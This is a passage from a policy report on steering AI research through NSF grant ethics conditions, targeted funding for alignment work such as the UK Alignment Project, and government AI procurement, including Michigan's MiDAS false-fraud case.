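Less than four weeks later, on December 12, NSF released a draft of its next rulebook for grants, the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2024). The draft instructed applicants to explain what benefits could follow if the project succeeded. Its "broader impacts" criterion, one of the two that reviewers apply to every proposal, concerned the potential to benefit society. Neither passage required anyone to consider potential harm. The draft had separate rules for certain dangers, such as making a pathogen more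 likely to cause a pandemic, but those would not apply to a typical AI project.

NSF never issued that version. After a presidential order on federal grants led to a rewrite of government-wide rules, NSF's *Policy Notice* (2025), dated December 8, postponed the new guide and made 16 changes to the old one. None of the changes carried out section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, though several carried out other sections. Universities that host a Confucius Institute, a Chinese government-backed centre for language and culture, became ineligible for NSF money without a waiver, and other new rules covered security training and reporting money from abroad.

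A new draft, *NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance*, followed in June 2026. In a presentation for prospective commenters, NSF (2026) explained that it had based this version on the December 2024 draft, which makes the new version less likely to include the ethics duty. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, summarises the main changes for FASEB, a federation of biology societies. They include immediate public access to published papers, stricter research security and wider powers to end grants, but nothing on harm to society. Cobb describes the list as a selection, so it may leave out a smaller change.

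The guidance was still a draft on September 10, when Neely (2026) reported the federation's objections in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*. NSF has promised another 30 days for comment before it finishes the text, which it hopes to issue in the early to middle part of the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Anyone can comment, including people who have never applied for a grant. A patient group or a teachers' union could use that round to ask NSF to carry out section 10343, and could suggest the wording.

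The condition could be worded simply. Stanford HAI advised NSF to have applicants describe possible harms as well as benefits in the broader impacts section of their proposals. Reviewers would then ask what harm the project could do, whether the team had a way to detect it and whether anyone on the team was qualified to deal with it. This would also fit existing law. The University of California (2026) pointed out in its comments on the draft that Congress requires NSF to keep broader impacts as one of its two criteria for judging proposals.

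Applicants could probably spare the time. One Stanford engineer recalled the team setting aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology. If all 43,000 applicants to NSF did the same, they would spend 86,000 hours a year, less than 2% of the 5.16 million hours that NSF estimates they already spend on proposals. Reviewers' time is scarcer. If NSF copied Stanford and sent only the successful proposals to two extra readers, it would need about 16,600 readings a year. But NSF has been moving towards fewer reviewers. According to the 2024 draft, three to ten outside experts usually assessed each proposal, while the 2025 notice set a minimum of two reviewers and allowed NSF staff to be one of them. An agency with few reviewers might send only the riskiest proposals to an ethics reader.

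### What enforcement adds

In the Stanford survey, about eight of the 26 respondents (31%) would go through the review again only if a funder required it, which gives some idea of how many researchers a voluntary scheme might lose. They had already found the review tolerable, so the share would probably be higher among researchers who had never tried it. Of the seed-grant teams that answered the survey, all those the panel had asked to respond would return voluntarily. The requirement therefore matters most for teams that see little reason for the review, some of which may in fact have little need for it.

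Withholding money ensures that researchers complete the process, but not that they think carefully about it. Some respondents said they took the statement seriously because they knew a panel would read it and didn't want to seem to have missed something obvious. A funder that required a statement but never read it would remove that incentive. It would also encourage applicants to copy one another's answers, a risk one Stanford interviewee raised.

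NSF's handling of the CHIPS and Science Act shows that the form of a requirement greatly affects how an agency carries it out. NSF now requires universities or researchers to certify that they comply with several of the Act's security provisions before they can receive money. Under the 2024 draft, a false certification could lead to prosecution. The Act's ethics section has led to a request for comments. Politics may explain part of the difference, since one stated purpose of the 2025 notice was to advance the administration's priorities. But it's also easier to write and check a rule about whether a university has a contract with a Confucius Institute than one about whether a scientist has thought hard enough about harm. Anyone drafting an ethics condition can make it easier to check by requiring specific actions that leave evidence.

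Penalties have to depend on what the researcher does. Cobb reports that the 2026 draft would let NSF suspend or end an award for reasons that include "changes in priorities". The University of California objects that students and research partners make commitments based on a grant, and that a shift in policy should affect only future awards. Such a rule would also make grants less effective at influencing behaviour, because a team that can lose its money after keeping all its promises has less reason to keep them.

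Another lesson from the university's comments is that the lead researcher should sign the statement about a project's risks. A university can certify that it told its researchers about a rule and collected their answers, but it can't guarantee facts that only the researcher knows.

The other lesson is that funders should pay for the work they require. The 2026 draft requires free public access to papers as soon as they appear. Its summary says that grants may no longer pay publication costs, though other passages still allow them. In 2025, University of California authors spent about $3.7 million of NSF money on such charges for about 1,300 articles. An ethics condition could also impose costs that the grant doesn't cover, though on a smaller scale. If a funder wants a team to test a diagnostic model on patients from five more hospitals, it should let the team include the tests in the budget.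 Otherwise the team will probably promise something cheaper.

### A model condition

The text below applies these lessons to a grant for AI research. A funder could adapt it to its own rules.

A funder can make ethics review a condition of a grant by requiring the lead researcher to submit a signed statement of one or two pages with the application. The statement describes the most serious harms that could follow if other people use the results, including harm to particular groups and to people in other countries. For each harm, it names an action the team will take, a date and the evidence that will show the team has done it. The budget may include the cost of these actions. Two reviewers, at least one from another field, read the statement before the team collects data or trains a model, and they suggest a remedy for any serious problem they find. The funder pays the first instalment after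 it has accepted the actions in writing. If it rejects them, it gives its reasons and allows 30 days for a reply. Each annual report includes the evidence due that year. If evidence is missing, the funder may withhold the next instalment until the team supplies it or the two sides agree on a change.

For the diagnostic model, the harm might be missed diagnoses among older women. The team could commit to publishing the model's error rates by age and sex before releasing the code, and the published table would be the evidence.

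Each clause has weak points, and most of them have already caused trouble at Stanford or NSF.

| Clause | How it could fail | Where the problem has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team writes that it can foresee no harm | The 2022 law expressly allows this answer |
| 1 | The team discusses risks to study participants, which an IRB already covers | 14 of 35 seed-grant statements at Stanford |
| 2 | The team says the harm is unlikely or makes a vague promise | Early Stanford statements, and the stress sensor |
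| 2 | The funder demands work that it won't pay for | Publication costs in NSF's 2026 draft |
| 3 | The review comes too late to change the design | A Stanford researcher who had already collected the data |
| 3 | Reviewers find problems but offer no remedy | Stanford panellists proposed specific safeguards for only 6 of 35 projects |
| 4 | The funder pays even though the reviewers object | Possible at Stanford, where the funder has the final decision, though the panel supported every project in the first year |
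| 5 | Nobody checks whether the team did what it promised | The 2022 law only tells NSF to "encourage" updates in annual reports |

Clause 5 is the least tested. The first-year evaluation at Stanford covered researchers' opinions and panellists' comments, but not whether teams kept their commitments. Withholding an instalment could also hurt students who are paid from the grant and had no say in the matter. A funder could limit the harm by withholding only the money for the part of the project that the unmet commitment concerns. The University of California similarly wants unaffected work to continue during a dispute with NSF.

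## Funding research in a chosen direction

An ethics review can change how a team carries out a project, but it usually happens after the team has chosen its topic. To get more people to study a neglected topic, such as AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), a funder has to influence that earlier choice. Money does attract researchers to new topics, but the best evidence, which comes from medicine, suggests that it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change topics even slightly. Most funders will therefore get more for their money by backing people who already work on closely related topics.

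### Choosing the form of support

A funder can offer a contract, a grant, a prize or access to computing. The US government's wartime Committee on Medical Research used contracts, which gave it control over the goals of the work. Ginexi explains in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that grants leave scientists to identify the right problems. A contract suits a funder that can describe the result it wants, such as software that detects a known fault in a model. If nobody knows which method will work, a grant is better because researchers can change course without renegotiating.

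A prize pays only for success, so entrants bear the cost of failure. This favours teams with their own money, and a prize works only if judges can reliably test for success. Free computing lets university researchers run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford, but it doesn't pay anyone's salary. A funder can also combine several kinds of support. DIGIT reported that the UK's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, offered grants of up to £1 million, venture capital from private funders and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

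An award has to be large enough to cover the cost of changing topic and long enough for a researcher to learn the new field, hire students and publish. The whole programme should also grow gradually, because training people takes time and a sudden rise in funding partly pushes up costs. When Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over five years, the increase probably achieved less than a slower one would have, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

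Wide eligibility brings in people whom the usual academic competitions miss. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply to the Alignment Project, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. But reviewers then have to judge applicants with very different track records.

Publication rules matter more in AI than in many fields because the companies that train the largest models usually don't receive the grants. Those companies can use a new safety method only if the researchers publish it in enough detail. A sensible rule would require funded teams to release their methods, code and failed experiments by a fixed date, but let them withhold details that would mainly help attackers.

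### What it costs to move a scientist

The best estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), a study of NIH grants. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside money for particular subjects and issues calls for proposals on them. Myers looked at which scientists applied to these calls and how much each call's subject differed from their past work.

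To measure that distance, Myers used an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents:

similarity(a, b) = Σ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ

Here wⱼ,ₐ is the weight of topic j in document a. It rises when the document mentions the topic often and few other documents mention it. Two papers that both discuss a rare virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss "cells".

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists whose past work put them in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call were much more likely to apply. This effect was roughly 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but their effect was much smaller than the effect of similarity.

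Myers then estimated how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic, allowing for the number of competitors each scientist expected. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, took about four times the funding. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next step, while a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about one standard deviation further away.

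Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of these calls. It is less certain that the scientists stay. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, summarises the draft as finding that the awards raised publications by 16% to 24%, but that many researchers returned to their main interests when the money ran out.

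Persuading researchers to change direction may cost less in AI than in biomedicine. Biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 apiece, whereas a computer scientist who moves from image recognition to alignment can keep the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may have had good reason to avoid some of those topics. But computer scientists also have specialised knowledge and firm preferences, which can discourage them from switching even when they need no new equipment.

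### A budget for a small field

If a fourfold increase adds $1 million a year, the original grant must be about $333,000 a year and the new one about $1.33 million. The table applies these figures to a funder that wants 50 laboratories to work on a neglected topic for three years.

| Who does the work | Cost per laboratory per year | Total for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 laboratories already close to the topic | $0.33 million | $50 million |
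| 40 that are close and 10 that must move | $0.33 million or $1.33 million | $80 million |
| 50 that must all move by one standard deviation | $1.33 million | $200 million |

The funder in the last row pays four times as much for the same number of laboratories. The option in the middle row is probably best for a new field, because it brings in some people with different training at a moderate cost. Funding doctoral students may cost even less, since they have less past work to abandon.

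The budget assumes that every laboratory that switches gets funded. Myers's estimate is based on the money scientists can expect, which depends on their chance of winning and the size of the award. An applicant with a one-in-five chance of $1.33 million can expect $267,000 on average, which is less than a guaranteed grant of $333,000. A funder that advertises large awards and rejects most applicants may therefore attract mainly people who would have done the work anyway.

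Targeted money should also have more influence when other grants are scarce. The Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF funding from roughly $7.2 billion to $3.9 billion, according to ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026). If ordinary grants shrank by nearly half, the cost of offering four times an ordinary grant would fall by the same proportion. That saving would not justify the cut, because some of the scientists a safety programme might recruit would leave research altogether.

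### When the United States restricted stem-cell funding

Funders can also try to steer researchers away from a line of research. Scientists in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but research on them was controversial because they come from embryos. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for work on cell lines that already existed, but not for work on new ones. This was the first federal money for the field, but scientists had expected looser terms and thought the newer lines had more potential.

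In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the effect of the 2001 US restriction on stem cell research. They compared papers citing 16 founding articles on stem cells with papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off in 1998 but faced no new restriction. Suppose that before 2001, US scientists wrote 100 papers in each field for every 100 written abroad. If that number later fell to 60 for stem cells but stayed at 100 for RNA interference, the estimated effect would be a 40% fall in US stem cell papers relative to those written abroad.

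The actual result was close to that. From 2002 to 2007, US work building on the founding articles was about 41% lower, relative to foreign work, than the comparison predicted. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to detect statistically.

Researchers at the top 25 US universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign co-authors was harmed less than purely American work. Furman and colleagues conclude that leading universities found other money and that some scientists worked with partners in countries with looser rules. Some states also provided money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

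The policy may not have caused the whole fall. US output was already down 51% in 2001, although the announcement came in August. The new administration had frozen decisions on NIH stem-cell applications while it reviewed the issue, so uncertainty probably caused some of the decline. The method also misses scientists who moved to animal cells or invented something unconnected to the founding articles. It therefore measures the loss to one line of research, which may be larger than the loss to science as a whole.

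A restriction on grants mainly affects researchers who have no other source of money, and AI researchers can often get money from companies. A public funder that refused to pay for some risky kind of AI research would probably stop it at poorer universities but not at leading laboratories.

### The genome project's money for ethics

Funders can also reserve part of a large research budget for studying the consequences of the research. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and aimed to read all of human DNA. The NIH and the Department of Energy, which ran the American part, spent between 3% and 5% of their genome budgets on studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications.

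This money helped create a new academic field. It paid for studies of genetic privacy, how patients respond to test results, and how employers and insurers might use those results. Some of this work informed the debate before Congress passed the 2008 Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which restricts how health insurers and employers can use genetic information.

Critics complained that the programme had little effect on science or policy. Its researchers wrote mainly for other academics, while the sequencing went ahead largely as planned. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives argued that the programme had no good way to turn findings into policy. Defenders reply that its job was to fund research and that laws take time.

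The 2008 law supports the defenders up to a point, but patient groups were also campaigning for protection, and Congress might have acted without the research. The critics' point about the science is harder to answer, because a fixed share of the budget guarantees ethicists money but gives nobody in the laboratory a reason to read their work. A funder could fix this by requiring technical teams to respond in writing to relevant findings before it releases the next instalment, much as Stanford requires researchers to answer its ethics panel before they get their grants.

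### Public programmes for AI safety

Britain has made some of the largest public investments in AI safety research. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, leads the Alignment Project, whose budget grew from £15 million at its launch in 2025 to £27 million. The ARIA agency, which funds high-risk research, runs a separate programme on mathematical guarantees that software is safe.

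| Programme | Money | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects | Making AI systems act as intended | First grants awarded in February 2026, applications closed |
| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | AI misuse, cyber-attacks and safeguards | Launched in March 2025 |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Tools for proving that software is correct | Refocused in May 2026 |
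| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About $20 million planned | Safety of systems that learn from data | Launched in 2023 with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy |

The Alignment Project's first grants went to teams in eight countries. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release from February 2026, attributes £5.6 million of the £27 million to OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. These companies add money and computing, but researchers who hope for a second grant may hesitate to criticise them. A public funder can reduce that risk by keeping donors out of decisions about individual projects.

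The same press release promised a second round in the summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Such interruptions make it harder to move people into a field, because a professor who has begun to retrain cannot know whether there will be money in two years.

ARIA's programme shows how quickly a research plan can go out of date. ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant to an organisation that would build specialised AI systems from early 2026 to the end of 2027. It required applicants to show that they could do the research and that they had "highly robust governance mechanisms" to keep their decisions in line with the programme's mission. ARIA dropped the plan before the work began. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general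 AI models had improved faster than expected, so the agency thought it would achieve more by building better tools for them to use.

ARIA later cancelled a second planned call, for uses such as energy grids and supply chains. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and its *Safeguarded AI* states that this had turned out to be wrong. The programme's money now goes mainly to verification tools and cybersecurity. A 2026 call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to teams that build secure products, which other teams then try to break into, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA let existing projects finish, which was fair to the researchers, and it reviews new applications every quarter so that it can adjust again. It was right to change course, but the teams that had prepared for the cancelled awards bore the loss.

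None of these funders appears to have compared the researchers it supported with similar ones it turned down. ARIA reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work. That shows the team did its work, but not that any supply chain became safer. The Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to expect much from them.

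### Relabelling old work

One objection to all these programmes is that researchers can take the money and carry on as before. A team that already makes image classifiers more accurate could describe the same work as "AI safety", since a more accurate classifier makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

Myers's findings suggest that scientists could not easily win targeted NIH grants just by changing a few words. If they could, they would not need four times the money to apply for less familiar topics. But NIH reviewers are experts in well-defined fields, and the boundaries of AI safety are much vaguer. The NSF tried to draw a boundary by excluding projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance, which would rule out the image classifiers.

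The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants have a reason to claim this whether or not it is true, so the requirement by itself does little to influence what gets researched, and the fund's other rules probably do more. Shortlisted applicants develop their proposals with one of the institute's researchers, who can steer them towards the problem the institute cares about. The fund usually pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. This makes it harder to spend the money on something else, but it also favours universities that can pay salaries until the money arrives.

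A funder could check for relabelling cheaply by looking at what its rejected applicants do next. If half of them do the same project with other money, the programme is probably paying for much work that would have happened anyway. Some of that spending may still be worthwhile if it keeps people in a small field who would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs.

### Small sums beside company budgets

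The other objection is that public programmes are too small to matter. The Alignment Project's £27 million was worth about $36 million when the project began, and private investors put nearly 8,000 times as much into US AI companies in 2025. If Myers's estimate held for AI, $36 million would shift the research of only nine established laboratories by one standard deviation for three years. The average grant of about £450,000 is far too little to shift 60 teams that much, so the project must be relying mostly on people who were already close to alignment or who cost less to move.

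But most company spending goes on products and computing, so it's a poor comparison for a research fund. The public money was substantial compared with spending on independent alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the original budget of about $20 million with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, a leading private funder, had spent on technical alignment research the year before.

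How far a small public fund goes depends on the kind of research. A mathematician can work on a proof about AI systems for the cost of a salary, but a team trying to train a leading model from scratch would use up the whole fund long before it finished. Experiments on existing models fall between these extremes, since they need some computing and often a company's permission to look inside the model. The AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models, so its advice may be worth more to some grantees than a larger award. A small public fund should therefore concentrate on theory, tests and tools that other researchers can reuse, especially where the results might embarrass the companies that could most easily pay for the research.

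## Writing AI requirements into government purchases

Grants can influence AI methods years before anyone has a product to sell, while government purchases come later. A government buyer has the most influence after it decides what it needs and before it signs the contract, because the supplier wants the money and the buyer can still refuse. But many AI purchases skip the usual checks, and few contracts contain testable terms about AI.

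Buyers can draw on existing guidance and templates. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on AI contracts, M-25-22, takes US federal agencies through a purchase from start to finish. Cities and states can use templates from the GovAI Coalition, which San José organised after suppliers hesitated to explain how their products handled data. About 50 agencies joined its first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By June 2026 it had members in 900 agencies, according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), which also recommends an international standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025, and the EU's model contract clauses.

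| Document | What a buyer can take from it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Steps and contract terms for the whole purchase | Binds only US federal agencies |
| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | 23 questions for suppliers | Suppliers can answer vaguely |
| GovAI Coalition Vendor Agreement | Contract terms on monitoring, audits and incidents | No use when nobody negotiates a contract |
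| San José's tiered review | A way to match the checks to the risk | Staff have to submit the purchase for review |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | A process that runs from defining the problem to monitoring the contract | Voluntary |
| EU model clauses | Contract terms for different levels of risk | Buyers outside the EU have to adapt them |

### Defining the need

Before looking at products, the buyer should write down what the system will do, who depends on it and what happens to those people when it makes a mistake. A city that wants a benefits chatbot might find that most callers ask why a payment is late, a question a chatbot can't answer without access to their records.

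Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency got this step badly wrong. In August 2011 the state hired a software company, Fast Enterprises, to build a system called MiDAS that would run unemployment benefits and look for fraud. An opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how it worked. The software compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Failing to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper led to a finding of deliberate fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any error was unintentional. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from tax refunds and wages. One woman who said she never saw the questionnaire received a bill for $7,095 in benefits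 and $28,380 in penalties.

Estimates of the error rate differ. In May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A local radio report, WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018), cites an internal review that found 93% of the accusations false. The two figures probably cover different groups of cases. In 2022 the legislature set aside $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people the state had accused, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

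MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it wasn't AI in the modern sense, but a buyer could make the same mistake with a more advanced system. Fast Enterprises wrote the code, and the agency supplied the rules for deciding who had committed fraud. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested that an examiner review each proposed decision. The agency automated the decisions anyway and did not turn off the automation until August 2015.

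Kim and Kesari argue that contract terms on transparency, bias testing and independent audits could have exposed the problem early. An audit might well have exposed it, but a bias test could have missed it because the rule about unanswered questionnaires applied to everyone. The agency would have done better to ask for software that found possible overpayments and passed them to an examiner.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that purchasing staff can prevent mistakes like this. According to a review in Jotwell, a purchasing office normally acts on behalf of the department that wants the system, so it is badly placed to restrain that department. Michigan's experience supports this objection. Somebody outside the department needs the power to question the plan before the government looks for a supplier.

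### Deciding how much to check

In San José, the Digital Privacy Office does that job. When a department asks to buy a system, the office rates the risk and approves low-risk requests without further review. For a high-risk system, it assesses the likely impact and requires the supplier to complete a fact sheet, which the cybersecurity and privacy teams then review. Testing and monitoring follow. The office does this with existing staff and has no budget line of its own.

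OMB makes a similar distinction for federal agencies, treating AI as "high-impact" when its output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to things like housing, credit and public services. A chatbot that gives out office hours would not qualify, but one that decides who can apply for benefits probably would. OMB tells agencies to consider every use they can reasonably foresee, since staff may find new uses for a system after the agency buys it.

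When purchasing requirements fail, it is usually because nobody asked for a review. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) calls purchasing a natural place to manage government AI because, in theory, governments acquire every tool through some kind of purchase. In interviews with city employees, Johnson and colleagues found ways around the process besides free tools and cheap ones bought with a government payment card. Cities "piggybacked" on contracts another government had negotiated, often without adding their own terms. Some suppliers added AI to software a city already used, and a few cities couldn't switch the new features off.

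Gifts can avoid the checks too. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Because no money changed hands, the deal did not need the city council's approval, and council members didn't know about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*

Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews in seven cities that most AI reaches cities without competitive bidding. The interviews can't establish how large the share is, but evidence from elsewhere is consistent with their conclusion. For *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, Hudig, Kallina and Singh (2026) interviewed buyers, suppliers and purchasing experts in the UK and the EU and found that AI often arrived through informal channels with less scrutiny. They propose six purchasing practices that could help but describe AI purchasing as still immature. The Open Contracting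 Partnership (2025) cites a poll in which over 60% of public servants had experimented with AI and only 35% had received any guidance.

Three of the seven US cities responded by creating an AI review separate from the purchasing process, so that it can also cover free tools. One of them built the review into an online system that handles all its purchases, so its staff were fairly confident they would catch any AI. Most of the other cities had nothing so centralised.

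Reviewers also need the authority to reject purchases. In one city, a supplier told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy required the review, and the director refused the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the suppliers had not met the cities' standards.

### Writing the solicitation

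The solicitation should describe the result the buyer wants and leave suppliers to propose how to achieve it. OMB strongly encourages this approach, which makes it easier to check a supplier's claims before signing and its performance afterwards. For the benefits chatbot, the city could leave the type of model open and ask for correct answers in English and Spanish at any hour, with a quick transfer to a human adviser.

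The solicitation should also include anything that could affect a supplier's price, because a company that learns about a testing requirement after winning the bid will either resist or charge extra. OMB tells agencies to disclose, where practicable, whether they expect a high-impact use and what documents the supplier will have to provide. Agencies should also ask for clear prices and a way to move their data and models to another supplier.

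GAO's April 2026 review examined 13 federal AI acquisitions and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. GAO chose them for variety, so they illustrate problems without showing how common each one is. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed had trouble defining requirements. The Defense Department first funded Maven, which picks out possible targets in aerial and satellite images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables and began adding performance measures before awarding new contracts.

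Writing careful requirements takes time. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract could take two years, by which point the technology was no longer innovative. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters. The contract left little room for AI terms, so FEMA could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Preparing standard AI terms in advance would reduce this conflict between speed and control.

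Price can be as hard to determine as performance. One supplier wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that helps an Army combat vehicle aim. The total would have been over $500 million a year, and the Army refused. For a chatbot service open to all federal agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA) chose to pay by use because it expected most employees to use it only lightly. A buyer should ask every bidder for the total cost, including computing, at low, expected and high use.

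### Questioning the suppliers

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers topics including a system's purpose, training data and performance. Suppliers must list the options and default settings for features that customers can adjust. Hundreds of suppliers have used the form, but their answers have often been poor.

In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed fact sheets from 1 to 3 for how much useful information they contained. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Suppliers did better at describing what their product was for, and 16 fact sheets earned the top score on this.

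Interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies showed that the two sides wanted different things from the form. Agencies hoped to use it to assess quality and risk. Many suppliers saw it as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also worried about giving information to competitors. A supplier might reveal more in private to a buyer with a contract to award, so these results may understate what a city can learn during a live bid.

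But even paying customers struggle to get answers. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers had refused to say whether they would train models on city data, or to break down accuracy by demographic group. Sales staff often didn't mention basic limitations unless someone asked. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false information with the supplier.

The fact sheet therefore works best as a starting point for questions. If a supplier reports "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", as one did, the buyer should ask how many questions were in the test, who wrote them, who marked the answers and which kinds of question the system got wrong. If the supplier worries about competitors seeing the detailed results, the buyer can offer to keep them confidential as far as public-records law allows. A supplier that still refuses should lose points or, for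 a high-risk system, be disqualified.

### Scoring the bids

In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, about ten employees gave each bid a score from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three finalists for live demonstrations. This works well enough for ordinary software, but buyers learn little from it about how often an AI system will be wrong.

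Staff may also lack the expertise to interpret the numbers. A privacy specialist in another city said that her department asked suppliers for a statistical measure of accuracy but didn't know what counted as a good result. Even a high figure can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claimants have committed fraud, and a system catches 900 of them but also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants. It would then flag 4,950 honest people, more than five times the number of fraudulent claimants it catches.

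| | Flagged as fraud | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the system is right about 94,950 of the 100,000 people. Yet 4,950 of its 5,850 accusations, or 85%, are false. A buyer of such a system should set a maximum share of false accusations before the bids arrive.

Bidders should have to meet that limit to win the contract. If performance is only one score among many, a cheap product with a good project plan can win despite failing the test. OMB tells agencies to test the systems on offer whenever feasible. The Maven team did this by awarding small contracts to several suppliers and comparing their systems before committing to a larger purchase.

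### Agreeing the contract

Few state contracts contain much about AI. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah.

| Type of provision | Share of provisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |

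The 215 contracts contain about 90 provisions on fairness and accountability, so more than half of the contracts have none. The count doesn't measure how strong each provision is, and one good testing clause could do more than ten vague promises. Some boilerplate is useful, such as terms about who pays when something goes wrong, but buyers can't rely on it to let them test for errors across different groups.

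Contracts also last a long time. Kim and Kesari found an average length of seven years in a 2023 collection of over 600 state contracts from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. More than four in five of the contracts came through a cooperative purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint. Sharing a contract saves work, but if the negotiating state leaves out a term, it can be missing in dozens of places. The best time to add AI terms is therefore during that first negotiation. A city that joins later should at least ask for its own addendum.

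The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement gives buyers terms they can attach to an ordinary contract. The supplier must have a plan for responding to AI incidents, fix the problems they reveal and let the government monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities in the interview study planned to use only the parts they cared about most. This is reasonable if a city has little leverage, but it gives up some of the advantage of cities using the same terms.

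OMB requires federal contracts to include terms on privacy, data ownership, testing and switching suppliers. These details matter after the contract begins. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights for a system that assessed storm damage from aerial images, so it couldn't share the results with state and federal partners. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

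The contract should also state who is responsible for the rules a system applies. When claimants sued over MiDAS, the contractors blamed the agency because it had set the policies. The district court let the case continue, partly because Fast Enterprises had configured nearly the whole system. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). People harmed by a government system can spend years finding out whether anyone will compensate them, so the buyer and supplier should agree in advance who pays for which kind of error.

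### Testing and monitoring

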